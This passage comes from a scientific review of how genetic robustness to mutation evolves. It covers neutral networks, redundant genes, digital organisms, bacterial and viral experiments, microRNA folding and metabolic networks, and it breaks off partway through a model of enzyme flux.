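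The smallest useful example has three genotypes in a line. The middle one has two working neighbours, and each end has one. If the population were spread evenly, the average number of working neighbours would be (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33. In an evolving population, suppose each end has a share *E* and the middle has a share *M*. The equation gives ⟨*d*⟩*E* = *M* for an end and ⟨*d*⟩*M* = 2*E* for the middle. Together they give ⟨*d*⟩² = 2, so the average is 1.41. The middle genotype has 41% of the population and each end has 29%. Individuals in the middle reproduce no faster than the others, but fewer of their offspring carry a fatal mutation.

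This result requires a population that contains many different mutants at once, so the population size times the mutation rate must be well above 1. In a smaller population, nearly all individuals have the same genotype. A new mutant usually disappears but occasionally replaces all the others. The population is as likely to move from an end to the middle as from the middle to that end, so it spends a third of its time at each genotype, and the average returns to 1.33.

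Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules of 18 units. They listed all 51,028 sequences in a network of sequences that fold into one chosen shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutants, and on average 12.0 of them kept the shape. The theory predicted that this average would rise to 15.7 in an evolving population. Simulated populations reached 15.7 whether the starting sequence had 5 mutants that kept the shape or 24. The average stayed near 12.0 when the product of population size and mutation rate was below 1, and reached 15.7 only when the product exceeded about 500.

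These figures separate two sources of robustness that are usually hard to tell apart. The 12.0 working neighbours come with the shape, without selection for robustness. The other 3.7 are adaptive, because robust sequences lose fewer offspring to mutation and so spread. In this example, selection made the population 31% more robust than an evenly spread one, but most of the robustness was intrinsic.

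Recombination strengthens the effect. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) uses random neutral networks to show that recombination concentrates a population in regions where genotypes have many working neighbours.

In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested the theory with a real enzyme, a cytochrome P450 produced in *E. coli*. They introduced an average of 1.4 mutations into the enzyme's gene in each generation and kept the variants with at least 75% of the original activity. In 22 small populations, each a single sequence, they tested one mutant per generation for 25 generations. In one large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations and let all those that met the activity threshold contribute equally to the next generation.

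They then mutated the evolved enzymes again. In the large population, 50% of the mutants still worked, compared with 39% in the small ones. The mutation rate and the required activity were the same in both treatments, but selection could not favour robust sequences in the small populations. The small populations therefore provide a baseline that is missing for most organisms, and the extra 11 percentage points in the large population came from selection. The main weakness is that there was only one large population, although the theory predicts little variation among large populations.

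Bloom and colleagues also estimated where this process could work in nature, based on the population size times the mutation rate per protein. This product is probably too small in humans and other multicellular organisms, about 10 to 100 in bacteria, and much higher in many viruses. They therefore expect extra robustness in many viral proteins and some bacterial ones. However, the experiment concerned small changes within a protein, and a protein that tolerates such changes does not help a cell that has lost the whole gene.

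### Whether selection can maintain a redundant gene

A second copy of a gene protects against the loss of the first. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) describes an experiment on cells with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Mutagenesis destroyed the fluorescence in 73.7% of the single-copy variants but only 59% of the double-copy ones. If each copy failed independently with a probability of 0.74, both would fail in 0.74² = 55% of cases, close to the observed 59%.

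When a gene duplicates, each copy protects against the loss of the other immediately, before selection has acted on the duplication. It is harder to explain how this protection lasts. Krakauer and Nowak (1999) point out that for redundancy to become widespread, genomes with two copies must first spread among genomes with one and then persist. But if either copy is enough, losing one does no immediate harm, so mutations should eventually destroy one of them. Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, argues that selection works against this decay because individuals with redundant genes have fewer offspring with harmful mutations. In small populations, this selection slows the decay substantially.

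Whether selection can stop the decay altogether depends on how the two genes differ. Martin Nowak and colleagues analysed this problem in 1997, and a simplified model shows the main condition. In the model, a fraction *x* of the copies of a main gene and a fraction *y* of the copies of its backup are disabled, and recombination pairs them at random in each generation. An organism dies if both of its genes are disabled. Mutation disables the main gene at rate *u*₁ and the backup at rate *u*₂.

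If the two genes work equally well, selection against dead copies of either one depends on how often both are dead, which is *xy*. Mutation and selection balance for both genes only if *u*₁ = *xy* and *u*₂ = *xy*, so the two mutation rates must be exactly equal. Otherwise the gene that mutates more often disappears. Even with equal rates, selection holds only the product *xy* constant, so chance can slowly increase *x* while *y* falls, until one gene is lost.

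Now suppose that the backup does the job slightly worse, so that an organism relying on it loses a fraction *c* of its fitness. The balance conditions become

*u*₁ = *x*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*y*] and *u*₂ = (1 − *c*)*xy*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *x* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/*c*. Both genes can therefore persist only if the inferior backup mutates less often than the main gene. With *u*₁ = 0.00001, *u*₂ = 0.000005 and *c* = 0.01, about 0.05% of the main genes and 1% of the backups are dead. If either fraction rises above its level, selection brings it back down. The backup must also be neither too good nor too bad, which at these mutation rates means that *c* has to lie between 0.000005 and 0.5.

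Two genes can also remain partly redundant for reasons unrelated to mutation. If the backup has another function, selection maintains it for that function. If the main gene often fails through chance errors in development, selection may maintain the backup for those failures alone. Its protection against mutation is then congruent, meaning a by-product of selection for robustness to those errors. The survival of a redundant gene is therefore not in itself evidence that selection favoured robustness to mutation.

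Krakauer and Plotkin (2002) made a different argument about population size, which assumes that redundancy itself lowers fitness. In a small population, harmful mutations build up by chance, so the total harm is greater than *U* and a mechanism that hides it is more beneficial. In a large population, selection removes mutants efficiently, and hiding their defects only keeps them in the population. They therefore expect large populations to evolve "antiredundancy", an increased sensitivity to mutation that helps selection remove mutants.

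This prediction is the opposite of what the 1/*U* condition and neutral-network theory suggest. De Visser and colleagues think the balance between the two effects depends on how fitness varies among genotypes. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016) simulated gene networks in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* and found that selection for robustness was less effective in small populations, which favours the older view for networks of that kind. So population size alone is a poor test of direct selection, and experiments that change the mutation rate are easier to interpret.

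### Digital organisms and survival of the flattest

If robustness is valuable enough, a slowly reproducing organism can defeat a faster one. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two asexual strains. One reproduces 1.5 times as fast as the other, but only one in ten of its mutations is harmless, compared with one in five in the slower strain. All other mutations are lethal. If a fraction *m* of offspring carry a mutation, the growth rates are

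fast strain: 1.5(1 − 0.9*m*)

robust strain: 1 − 0.8*m*.

The fast strain wins by 0.83 to 0.60 when half of all offspring carry a mutation, but the robust strain wins by 0.20 to 0.15 when all of them do. The robust strain starts to win when *m* exceeds about 0.91. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", because the robust strain occupies a lower but flatter fitness peak, where a mutation reduces fitness less.

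The first clear demonstration used digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. The experiment in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) started with 40 ancestors. Each gave rise to two populations in identical environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the researchers selected the 12 pairs in which the organism from the low-mutation population reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and had each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won at low rates and the slower, more robust one won at high rates. In two pairs, the organism that lost at high rates reproduced more than ten times as fast as the winner without mutations.

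The design supports an adaptive origin unusually well, because the populations in each pair shared an ancestor and an environment. The difference in robustness must therefore come from the difference in mutation rate or from chance, and chance would not produce the same reversal 12 times. But because the researchers chose the pairs with the largest differences in speed, the result does not show how often robustness evolves with such a large reduction in speed. Wilke and Adami could not fully explain how the programs became robust, but they suspect that the programs encoded their instructions more redundantly and lost some highly optimised functions. Extra non-functional code was not necessary, since robustness also evolved when program length was fixed.

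Rünneburger and Le Rouzic also found that the rate and size of mutations affected robustness more than the structure of the network did in their simulations. More frequent and larger mutations reduced the typical effect of a mutation on gene expression by a factor of up to about 60. However, most of this reduction was in genes whose own expression did not directly affect fitness.

### Bacteria after 10,000 and 50,000 generations

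Experiments with bacteria have given less support to direct selection. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elena and Lenski (2001) inserted pieces of DNA at 12 random places in the genomes of two strains of *E. coli*. One strain had evolved for 10,000 generations in a simple laboratory medium, and the other was its ancestor. If robustness had increased, the insertions should have harmed the evolved strain less than its ancestor, but they did not.

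De Visser and colleagues suggest two explanations for this result. Robustness may have failed to evolve because the mutation rate was too low or the experiment too short. Alternatively, the bacteria may have become robust only to the kinds of mutation that arose as they evolved, which the artificial insertions did not reproduce.

A much larger study gives some reason to doubt both readings. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, examined the same long-running experiment after 50,000 generations. They made more than 100,000 different insertions, disrupting over 78% of the genes, and compared their effects in the ancestors and in one clone from each of the 12 evolved populations. Two clones gave unreliable measurements, and the other ten showed no consistent change in the average effect of an insertion. On average,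 insertions became significantly less harmful in two clones and more harmful in three.

Couce and colleagues also counted essential genes, which the bacteria could not lose without dying or growing extremely slowly. They found 77 dispensable genes that became essential in at least one population and 97 essential genes that became dispensable in at least one. Most of the 97 became dispensable in a single population, where two large stretches of DNA, containing about 300 and 25 genes, had duplicated. In the other populations, significantly more genes became essential than dispensable, so by this measure the bacteria usually became less robust to gene loss.

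The experiment was thus long enough for many individual genes to change in importance, and an unlucky set of 12 insertions cannot explain the lack of an increase in robustness. The second reading is also weaker than it looks, because insertions usually disable a gene, and spontaneous mutations that do the same are common. Couce and colleagues estimate that such mutations made up more than half of the early beneficial mutations in these populations, so the bacteria had often encountered gene loss.

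A low mutation rate remains a good explanation for why the *E. coli* populations did not become more robust to gene loss. The bacteria were also still adapting, with fitness gains of more than 70%, whereas adaptive robustness should accumulate mainly after a population reaches its optimum. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) reports simulations in which selection favoured high robustness in constant environments but lower robustness after the environment changed. The *E. coli* result therefore does not rule out direct selection for robustness in general, but it shows that tens of thousands of generations of adaptation need not increase robustness to gene loss.

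### RNA viruses

RNA viruses mutate far more often than bacteria, so selection for robustness should be stronger in them. *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus* (Montville, Froissart and colleagues, 2005) tested this by giving some viruses another form of protection. When several viruses infect the same cell, one with a defective gene can use proteins made by the others. Viruses that often share cells should therefore gain less from robustness of their own.

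The researchers let φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, evolve for 300 generations. In three populations, they regularly mixed one virus with every 500 bacterial cells, so viruses rarely shared a cell. In three others, they mixed five viruses with every cell, and about 97% of infected cells contained more than one. They then started a lineage from each of ten viruses per population and put all 60 lineages through 20 bottlenecks of a single virus. Bottlenecks this narrow let harmful mutations persist by chance, and each lineage acquired about one.

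As the researchers had predicted, the viruses that had often shared cells were less robust. Their fitness fell more and varied more between lineages. They did not mutate more often than the other viruses, and the two groups had started the bottlenecks with equal fitness, so neither mutation rate nor starting fitness can explain the result. But there were only three populations per treatment, and few individual lineages changed significantly. Montville and colleagues also did not establish whether solitary viruses had gained robustness relative to their ancestor. The shared-cell viruses may instead have lost it, which would show that selection maintains robustness but not that it created it.

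Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, looked for survival of the flattest in vesicular stomatitis virus, an animal virus. They adapted two populations with different histories to the same cells, then compared them. The first contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many that grew poorly, while growth in the second was more uniform. They put 24 lineages from each population through repeated bottlenecks and estimated the harm per mutation at 44% in the first and 6% in the second.

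The fast population won in direct competition without treatment. When the researchers added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, the robust population won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also shifted the competition in the robust population's favour. After treatment, the robust viruses still contained more mutations than the fast ones, so they were not simply better at keeping the mutagen out of their genomes.

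The experiment shows that selection can favour a robust virus over a faster one when mutations are frequent enough. Because the two populations already differed when the experiment began, it cannot explain why the virus was robust. Intrinsic or congruent robustness would have given the virus the same advantage once the researchers added the mutagen.

High mutation rates also do not guarantee robustness. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* reports that at least a third of random single-letter changes kill a typical single-stranded RNA virus, and the rest reduce its fitness by 10–13% on average. Sanjuán and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to small, compact genomes with little redundancy, and note that large viral populations remove mutants efficiently. The pattern fits Krakauer and Plotkin's argument, but compact genomes could produce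 it even if that argument were wrong.

### Gene expression in yeast

Experiments can show only what selection does over short periods. Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, looked for traces of selection's long-term effects in the activity of more than 5,000 yeast genes. They measured how constant each gene's activity was across 35 environments, as a measure of environmental robustness, and across 167 knockouts of other genes and 30 wild strains, as two measures of genetic robustness.

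Proulx and colleagues' test relies on the fact that the severity of mutations hardly affects the advantage of a buffer. Direct selection for genetic robustness should therefore be strongest in genes that can buffer many others, which they took to be those whose proteins interact with many other proteins. Selection for environmental robustness should instead be strongest in the genes that matter most for fitness. If genetic robustness is only a by-product of environmental robustness, it should have no separate relationship with a gene's position in the network of protein interactions.

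The two kinds of robustness were correlated, as the congruent explanation predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.26 between constancy across environments and constancy across knockouts. But the number of interacting proteins correlated more strongly with genetic robustness (0.10 for knockouts and 0.11 for wild strains) than with environmental robustness (0.04). Proulx and colleagues concluded that direct selection had played a part.

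Correlations of about 0.1 leave almost all the variation between genes unexplained. The results also fit the theory only partly, because genes that are lethal when deleted also had higher genetic robustness, although the theory predicted that a gene's importance would make little difference. The comparison has no ancestor or control population, so some other property of highly connected genes could make their activity stable. The study is much weaker evidence for direct selection than the experiments that changed the mutation rate or the population size.

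### Evidence that would identify direct selection

The clearest test compares populations that differ only in mutation rate, as in the digital organism experiments. If robustness has an intrinsic origin, these populations should be equally robust once they perform the function equally well. If it has a congruent origin, they should be equally robust when they live in the same environment.

Direct selection should also produce protection against the kinds of damage that the population has met. A bacterium that evolved under frequent small mutations may remain just as vulnerable to the loss of a whole gene. However, protection that extends to other disturbances can still have evolved by selection. The enzymes from Bloom and colleagues' large population resisted both mutation and heat better than those from the smaller one, although the treatments differed only in population size. If biologists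 had found these enzymes in nature, they might have assumed that selection for heat resistance had made them robust to mutation.

A buffer that reduces fitness in some way is less likely to be a pure by-product, because selection should remove it unless it also brings a benefit. De Visser and colleagues would count a buffer with no other function as excellent evidence that selection favoured robustness, especially if it had such a drawback. That evidence would not show whether the benefit came from protection against mutations or against the environment. To help separate the two, they propose letting bacteria with normal and raised mutation rates evolve, then comparing how much chaperone they produce. If the temperature and other conditions were the same for both, a consistent increase in the fast-mutating strains would point to mutation as the cause.

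## Testing whether robustness to mutation followed from robustness to the environment

Every organism experiences changes in temperature and food supply, but few of its genes carry a new mutation. A mechanism that protects against heat or hunger therefore helps most of the organisms that have it. If the mechanism also reduces the effects of mutations, genetic robustness can evolve even where direct selection for it would be too weak.

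### Comparing the two pressures

Environmental variance, *V*ₑ, is the variation that environmental disturbances cause in a trait. *V*ₘ is the variation caused by only a single generation's mutations. De Visser and colleagues cite estimates by Houle and colleagues (1996) that *V*ₘ/*V*ₑ is roughly 0.001 to 0.01. If fitness falls with the square of a trait's distance from its best value, the average loss is proportional to the variance. A buffer that halves both variances would then prevent 100 to 1,000 times as much fitness loss by reducing environmental effects as by reducing the effects of that generation's mutations.

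The ratio overstates the difference, because a harmful mutation usually stays in a population for several generations and the buffer hides its effects in each one. But the environmental advantage does not depend on the mutation rate. Selection can therefore favour such a buffer in populations much smaller than 1/*U*, where protection against mutation alone would give too small an advantage.

Robustness to mutation can follow from robustness to the environment, called a congruent origin, only if the same mechanism buffers both kinds of disturbance and environmental disturbance was common in the organism's history. If the two kinds of robustness have separate biological bases, they can evolve independently (*Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, 2021). The best value of the trait must also stay the same across environments. Where it changes, de Visser and colleagues expect selection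 to make the trait change with the environment instead of staying constant.

The genetic code meets the first condition almost by definition. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, each of which specifies an amino acid. A misreading can put the same wrong amino acid into a protein as a mutation would, so a code that makes one kind of error less harmful also makes the other less harmful. *Congruent evolution of genetic and environmental robustness in microRNA* (Szöllősi and Derényi, 2008) describes a comparison of the natural code with 10,000 random ones, only two of which kept polarity, a chemical property of amino acids, more similar after a one-letter change. The paper cites this as support for the view that the code evolved to limit harm from mutations, whereas *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* treats the code as protection against misreading. The comparison cannot decide between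 these views, because both predict the same result.

### RNA shapes and heat-shock proteins

RNA molecules also have a shared mechanism, and its physics is simple enough to calculate. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, or letters, that pair with one another and fold the chain into a shape. Heat makes the molecule fluctuate among shapes, and it takes shape *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ/*kT*) / *Z*,

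where *E*ᵢ is the energy of the shape, *T* the temperature, *k* a physical constant and *Z* the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ancel and Fontana (2000) simulated a population of RNA molecules evolving toward a target shape. They found that the shapes a molecule visits through heat tend to be the shapes that its mutants prefer, and they called this correlation plastogenetic congruence.

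A molecule with two shapes illustrates the reason. At body temperature, *kT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. If the target shape is 1 kilocalorie per mole more stable than its rival, the molecule spends about 16% of its time in the rival shape. If it is 4 kilocalories per mole more stable, the molecule spends only 0.15% of its time there. If a mutation then makes the target shape 2 kilocalories per mole less stable, the first molecule switches to the rival shape, while the second keeps the target. Selection for a molecule that holds its shape in the heat therefore also produces one that holds its shape after a mutation.

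Xia and Levitt reported a similar correlation in simplified models of proteins in 2002. But when the two kinds of robustness share a mechanism, selection for either one can produce the other. The enzymes that Bloom and colleagues evolved in a large population became more resistant to heat because selection had favoured resistance to mutation. A correlation between the two kinds of robustness therefore supports the first condition for a congruent origin, but does not show whether mutation or the environment drove the evolution.

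Heat-shock proteins, chaperones that many cells make more of when hot, are the best-known candidates in whole organisms. De Visser and colleagues report that fruit flies with extra copies of one of them, Hsp70, recovered faster from a heat shock. Disabling another, Hsp90, revealed hidden genetic differences in fruit flies and in the plant *Arabidopsis*. Hermisson and Wagner's objection to Waddington's heat-shock experiment also applies to the Hsp90 result, since the hidden differences could have accumulated while Hsp90 worked.

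This problem doesn't arise for the *E. coli* strains that regained fitness with extra GroEL, a chaperone protein, because their mutations were already harmful before the researchers added it. GroEL therefore protects against mutations that are harmful without it. The historical condition is harder to establish. Chaperones also have vital functions in unstressed cells, so heat may not be why cells have as much of them as they do.

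### Noise in gene expression

Environmental robustness, in the sense biologists use here, includes robustness to chance events inside the organism. Genetically identical cells in the same surroundings make different amounts of a protein, largely because a cell often contains only a few transcripts of a gene, the RNA copies from which it makes the protein. Draghi and Whitlock (2015), in *Robustness to noise in gene expression evolves despite epistatic constraints*, modelled how selection could reduce this noise. In their simplest version, the trait's value is

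*z* = *e* · *n*,

where *n* is the number of transcripts, which varies by chance around an average *Y*, and *e* combines the amount of protein made from each transcript with that protein's effect on the trait. The average trait value is *eY* and its standard deviation is *e*√*Y*.

If a gene makes 10 transcripts on average and each adds 10 to a trait, the trait averages 100 with a standard deviation of 32. With 1,000 transcripts that each add 0.1, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is only 3.2. Changing only the number of transcripts or only their effect moves the average away from its best value, but genes in the simulations still evolved higher expression and smaller effects, mostly through small changes that were each beneficial.

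This way of reducing noise would not increase robustness to mutations that reduce expression. In both cases, a mutation that halves *Y* lowers the average from 100 to 50, and deleting the gene lowers it to zero. Negative feedback, in which a gene's product slows its own production, also evolved in the simulations. It could partly compensate for a mutation that lowers expression, but not for deletion of the gene. Draghi and Whitlock cite earlier suggestions that evolving less noise also changes robustness to mutation. Their equation shows that this depends on how the organism reduces the noise.

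### The microRNA dispute

The longest argument over congruence concerns microRNAs, RNA molecules of about 22 letters that regulate other genes. A cell cuts each one out of a longer precursor, which must fold into a hairpin for the enzyme Dicer to cut it in the right place. Software can predict how the precursor and all its one-letter mutants fold. It can also generate other sequences that fold into the same hairpin, giving researchers the random working alternatives they lack for most biological systems.

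In 2006, Borenstein and Ruppin compared natural microRNA precursors with artificial sequences that fold into the same hairpin shape. They made the artificial sequences by inverse folding, in which a program changes a random sequence until it folds into the required shape. Mutants of the natural precursors kept closer to their original shape than mutants of the artificial ones did, so the hairpin shape alone could not explain the robustness. The natural precursors also had somewhat more stable folds, but stability and robustness to mutation were only weakly correlated. They concluded that selection had favoured robustness to mutation directly.

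Shu, Bo and colleagues (2007), in *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures*, reached a similar explanation from similar data. They compared each of 1,082 microRNA precursors from six species with 1,000 artificial sequences that formed similar hairpins. In further comparisons, the artificial sequences also matched the precursor's proportions of the four letters and of neighbouring pairs of letters. About 73% of the precursors were significantly more robust to mutation than the artificial hairpins, 84% had significantly more stable folds, and 61% had both properties.

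The overlap of 61% is weak evidence of a link, because 0.73 × 0.84, or 61%, of the precursors would have both properties by chance if the two were unrelated. The evidence for a link is the correlation of 0.40 between the two scores. Shu and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Borenstein and Ruppin to the artificial sequences. Most of the natural precursors' extra stability had disappeared when they were compared with the inversely folded sequences of the 2006 study, which removed much of the case for a congruent origin.

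Szöllősi and Derényi then found a flaw in inverse folding. The program stops at the first sequence that folds correctly, which tends to lie near the edge of the neutral network, where fewer mutants than average keep the shape. Natural precursors have been drifting through the network for millions of years, so they would look robust by comparison even if selection had never favoured robustness. To correct this bias, they let each artificial sequence drift too, trying four random changes for every letter and keeping those that preserved the shape.

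For each of 3,641 precursors, they calculated the share of artificial sequences that were at least as robust as the natural one. This share would average 0.5 if natural precursors were ordinary members of the network. When robustness was measured by the number of mutants that kept exactly the same shape, the average was 0.37 with plain inverse folding and 0.44 after the drift, which was no longer significantly different from 0.5 overall. Natural precursors still did better on a looser measure, the similarity of the mutants' shapes to the original, where the average rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. Borenstein and Ruppin's first result was therefore partly an artefact of the control, but some extra robustness remained.

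Szöllősi and Derényi also changed the measure of environmental robustness. Earlier studies had used the energy of the most stable fold, but a molecule with a very stable fold may have other shapes that are almost as stable. They instead calculated the probability that heat leaves the molecule in a shape that differs from its preferred one by at most 25 base pairs. This probability had a correlation of 0.73 with mutational robustness, while the folding energy had a correlation of only 0.22. By the new measure, 28% of the precursors were significantly robust to heat, while 17% were significantly robust to mutation.

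The physics of folding produces this correlation, so the correlation cannot show whether selection favored robustness to heat or to mutation. Szöllősi and Derényi argue for heat on the basis of population size. In neutral-network theory, direct selection for robustness to mutation is effective only if the population size times the mutation rate is well above 1. From the estimates they report and a precursor length of about 85 letters, the product is roughly 0.02 in humans and 0.3 in fruit flies. Such selection should therefore be ineffective in these animals, whereas every molecule is exposed to heat in every generation.

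Price and colleagues (2011) instead compared each modern fruit-fly microRNA precursor with its own reconstructed ancestral sequence. Rodrigo and Elena report in *MicroRNA Precursors Are Not Structurally Robust but Plastic* that this comparison showed a small and only marginally significant decrease in mutational robustness over millions of years. Price and colleagues concluded that selection had preserved the hairpin because the cell needs it, and had not favoured robustness to either mutation or the environment. On this account, the robustness is mostly intrinsic. But the comparison covers only the period since the reconstructed ancestors, so selection could have acted on robustness earlier.

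Rodrigo and Elena questioned whether there was any extra robustness to explain. They argued that Szöllősi and Derényi's artificial sequences had not drifted far enough. In the stem of a hairpin, each letter pairs with one on the other side, and changing either usually breaks the pair. A walk that changes one letter at a time therefore rejects many steps and may stay near its starting point. Rodrigo and Elena also allowed both letters of a pair to change together, which let the sequences move deeper into the network.

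With this control, natural precursors from humans, a worm, a plant and a virus were no more robust than the artificial ones. In each group, at most 4% were significantly robust to mutation, about what chance would produce, while 4% to 16% were significantly fragile. Robustness to simulated changes in the environment showed the same pattern. When Rodrigo and Elena used the earlier controls, they got values similar to those reported before, so the change of control explains the disagreement.

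Within three of the four groups, precursors that were more robust to mutation were also more robust to the environment. So the mechanism needed for a congruent explanation was present, but it had not made the precursors unusually robust.

The choice of control remains open to dispute. Garcia-Martin, Bayegan and colleagues (2016), in *RNAdualPF*, generated sequences that were especially suited to a given shape. Compared with these, worm precursors looked significantly robust when the proportion of the letters G and C was free to vary, but significantly fragile when it had to match the natural proportion. G and C form the strongest pairs, so their proportion affects how stable a fold is. However, Shu and colleagues still found robust precursors after matching the proportions of letters. A claim of excess robustness therefore depends on how the comparison sequences were generated, as well as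 on which properties they share with the natural sequence.

All these studies also rely on predicted folds. A mutant that folds slightly differently may still be a good precursor if Dicer can cut it, and one that folds correctly may fail for another reason. Measuring how well cells process the mutants would test the robustness of the function itself.

### Metabolism in changing environments

Cells that live on many foods may need many metabolic pathways, and these could replace one another when a gene is lost. Soyer and Pfeiffer simulated this process in *Evolution under Fluctuating Environments Explains Observed Robustness in Metabolic Networks* (2010). Their networks started with a few unspecialised enzymes, which could duplicate and specialise. Some networks evolved in one of three constant media: two minimal media with different nutrients and a rich medium with the nutrients of both.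 Others had to grow in all three, and their fitness was the geometric mean of their three growth rates.

At each step, the program adopted the mutation that increased fitness most. There was no population of competing mutants, so a network could not gain an advantage by having more robust offspring. Robustness to mutation therefore could not have been selected for, and any difference in it between the two groups must come from the environment.

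Networks from the fluctuating environment averaged 4.1 independent fluxes (roughly, separate routes that material can take through the network), compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for networks from constant media. The extra routes protected against gene loss, especially in the rich medium, where all the nutrients were available at once. In that medium, networks from the fluctuating environment kept about 42% of their normal performance after losing a single-function enzyme, compared with 8% to 13% for networks from constant media.

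Soyer and Pfeiffer call this robustness "apparent". When they measured the effect of each knockout over all three media, the advantage disappeared, because a pathway that is a spare in the rich medium may be the only one that works in a minimal medium. Because overall fitness is a geometric mean, a knockout that stops growth in one medium reduces it to zero. Part of the advantage remained in a variant of the model in which enzymes kept slight activity for other reactions. The spare pathways resemble yeast genes that are dispensable only in the laboratory, which selection maintains for conditions that the experiment leaves out.

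Such a gene can survive even if the conditions that require it are rare. Soyer and Pfeiffer cite a calculation in which selection maintains a gene with advantage *s* in some environment if that environment returns at least once every *s*/*u* generations, where *u* is the rate at which mutation disables the gene. With an advantage of 1% and a mutation rate of one in a million, once every 10,000 generations is enough. Researchers could therefore observe an organism for years without seeing the conditions that maintain the gene.

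When the networks from the fluctuating environment continued to evolve in a constant medium, they lost the robustness they had gained. Soyer and Pfeiffer predicted that bacteria in long experiments under constant conditions would lose robustness too. Couce and colleagues later found that more genes became essential than dispensable in most of their *E. coli* populations, which partly fits this prediction. But they did not compare these populations with others in a changing environment, so the constant conditions may not be the cause.

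*Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tested the same idea on models of real metabolism. The models list the chemical reactions that an organism can carry out, as inferred largely from its genome. The researchers asked whether organisms that can grow on more sources of carbon are also better able to lose reactions. They measured fragility by the probability of failure,

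*F* = Σ *w*(*d*) *f*(*d*),

where *w*(*d*) is the probability that mutations disable exactly *d* reactions, *f*(*d*) is the share of all combinations of *d* reactions whose loss stops growth, and the sum runs over all values of *d*. A lower *F* means a more robust network.

Their small example has six reactions. The network stops if it loses one essential reaction, either of two pairs, or either of two triplets. If each reaction has a 10% chance of failing, *F* is 11.9%, and the essential reaction accounts for 10 percentage points of that. When failures are rarer, the pairs and triplets matter even less, and *F* is close to the number of essential reactions multiplied by the failure rate. The researchers set that rate at 0.0001, so an *F* of 2.87%, the average for *E. coli* and its close relative *Shigella*, corresponds to about 290 essential reactions.

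They calculated *F* for growth on glucose in 53 models of *E. coli* and *Shigella*, 406 of *Salmonella* and 30 of fungi. Within each group, *F* did not correlate with the number of carbon sources the organism could use. Many of the *E. coli* models had nearly the same *F*, although the number of sources they could grow on ranged from 167 to 186. Among the *Salmonella* models, 213 had the same *F* but could use between 143 and 168 sources.

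The structure of the networks explains this result. Each additional carbon source came with about 3.3 additional reactions, most of which only carried it into the cell, where it entered the same central pathways as the others. Many of the essential reactions helped make amino acids, which the cell needs whatever it eats, so an extra carbon source did not provide a substitute for those reactions.

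The study counts against one version of the congruent explanation, in which a wider diet creates spare pathways that also protect growth on glucose. It covers less than its title suggests, because the number of usable carbon sources is a poor measure of the environments in which a lineage evolved and doesn't reflect heat or noise within cells. The models also leave out regulation and treat duplicate genes for the same enzyme as a single reaction. Among *E. coli* and *Shigella*, *F* ranged only from 2.78% to 2.95%, which left little variation for any environmental factor to explain.

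The two studies also measured robustness under different conditions. Soyer and Pfeiffer found the largest effect in a rich medium, while the 2020 comparison used glucose alone. The *E. coli* and *Shigella* models in that comparison became considerably more robust when given every usable carbon source, as the simulations would predict. Changing environments may therefore explain why so many genes look dispensable in rich media, but not why cells tolerate gene loss on a single carbon source. Matias Rodrigues and Wagner (2009), in *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks*, suggest that *E. coli*'s robustness on a single carbon source is typical of networks with the same abilities, which favours an intrinsic origin.

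### Separate buffers and shared causes

A congruent explanation fails if the buffer works against the environment but not against mutation. A nest protects an animal from cold, for example, but does not repair a defective enzyme. Molecular buffers can also be specific to certain disturbances. De Visser and colleagues describe work by Rutherford (2000) on fruit flies, in which Hsp90, a protein that protects against disturbances from outside, did not reduce random differences between the left and right sides of the body, a standard measure of developmental noise. In an experiment by Scharloo (1988), flies became more symmetrical in the number of certain bristles, but the environment still caused as much variation between flies as before. If protection against one environmental disturbance need not extend to another, we cannot assume that it extends to mutation.

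Correlations between traits can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a shared buffer where none exists. Hallgrímsson and colleagues (2002) compared 262 limb measurements from fetal mice and found that traits with less developmental noise also varied less in response to the external environment. One mechanism may reduce both kinds of variation, but de Visser and colleagues point out that stronger selection on some traits may instead have given each of them several separate buffers.

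The number of genes behind a trait can produce the same correlation without any buffering. If a trait is the average of *n* equal and independent contributions, disturbances that affect each contribution separately cause variance proportional to 1/*n*. A trait with 100 contributions then has a tenth of the variance of one with 10, whether the disturbances are mutations or chance events in development. A shared cause of this sort could also explain the correlation that Proulx and colleagues found between the two kinds of robustness in yeast.

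## Testing whether robustness comes with the function itself

A trait that depends on many parts often changes little when one of them changes, even if selection has never favoured that stability. In 1981, Henrik Kacser and James Burns argued that metabolism works this way. De Visser and colleagues write that Kacser and Burns considered dominance inevitable in metabolic pathways and saw no need for an evolutionary explanation. Wright had explained dominance by the levelling-off of enzyme output, but he still thought selection could modify it.

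### Flux through a chain of enzymes

Consider a chain of *n* enzymes, each of which turns one substance into the next. The flux *J* is the amount of material that passes through the chain per second. In the simplest case, every reaction can run in both directions, and enzyme *i* works at the rate

*v*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ₋₁ − *S*ᵢ),

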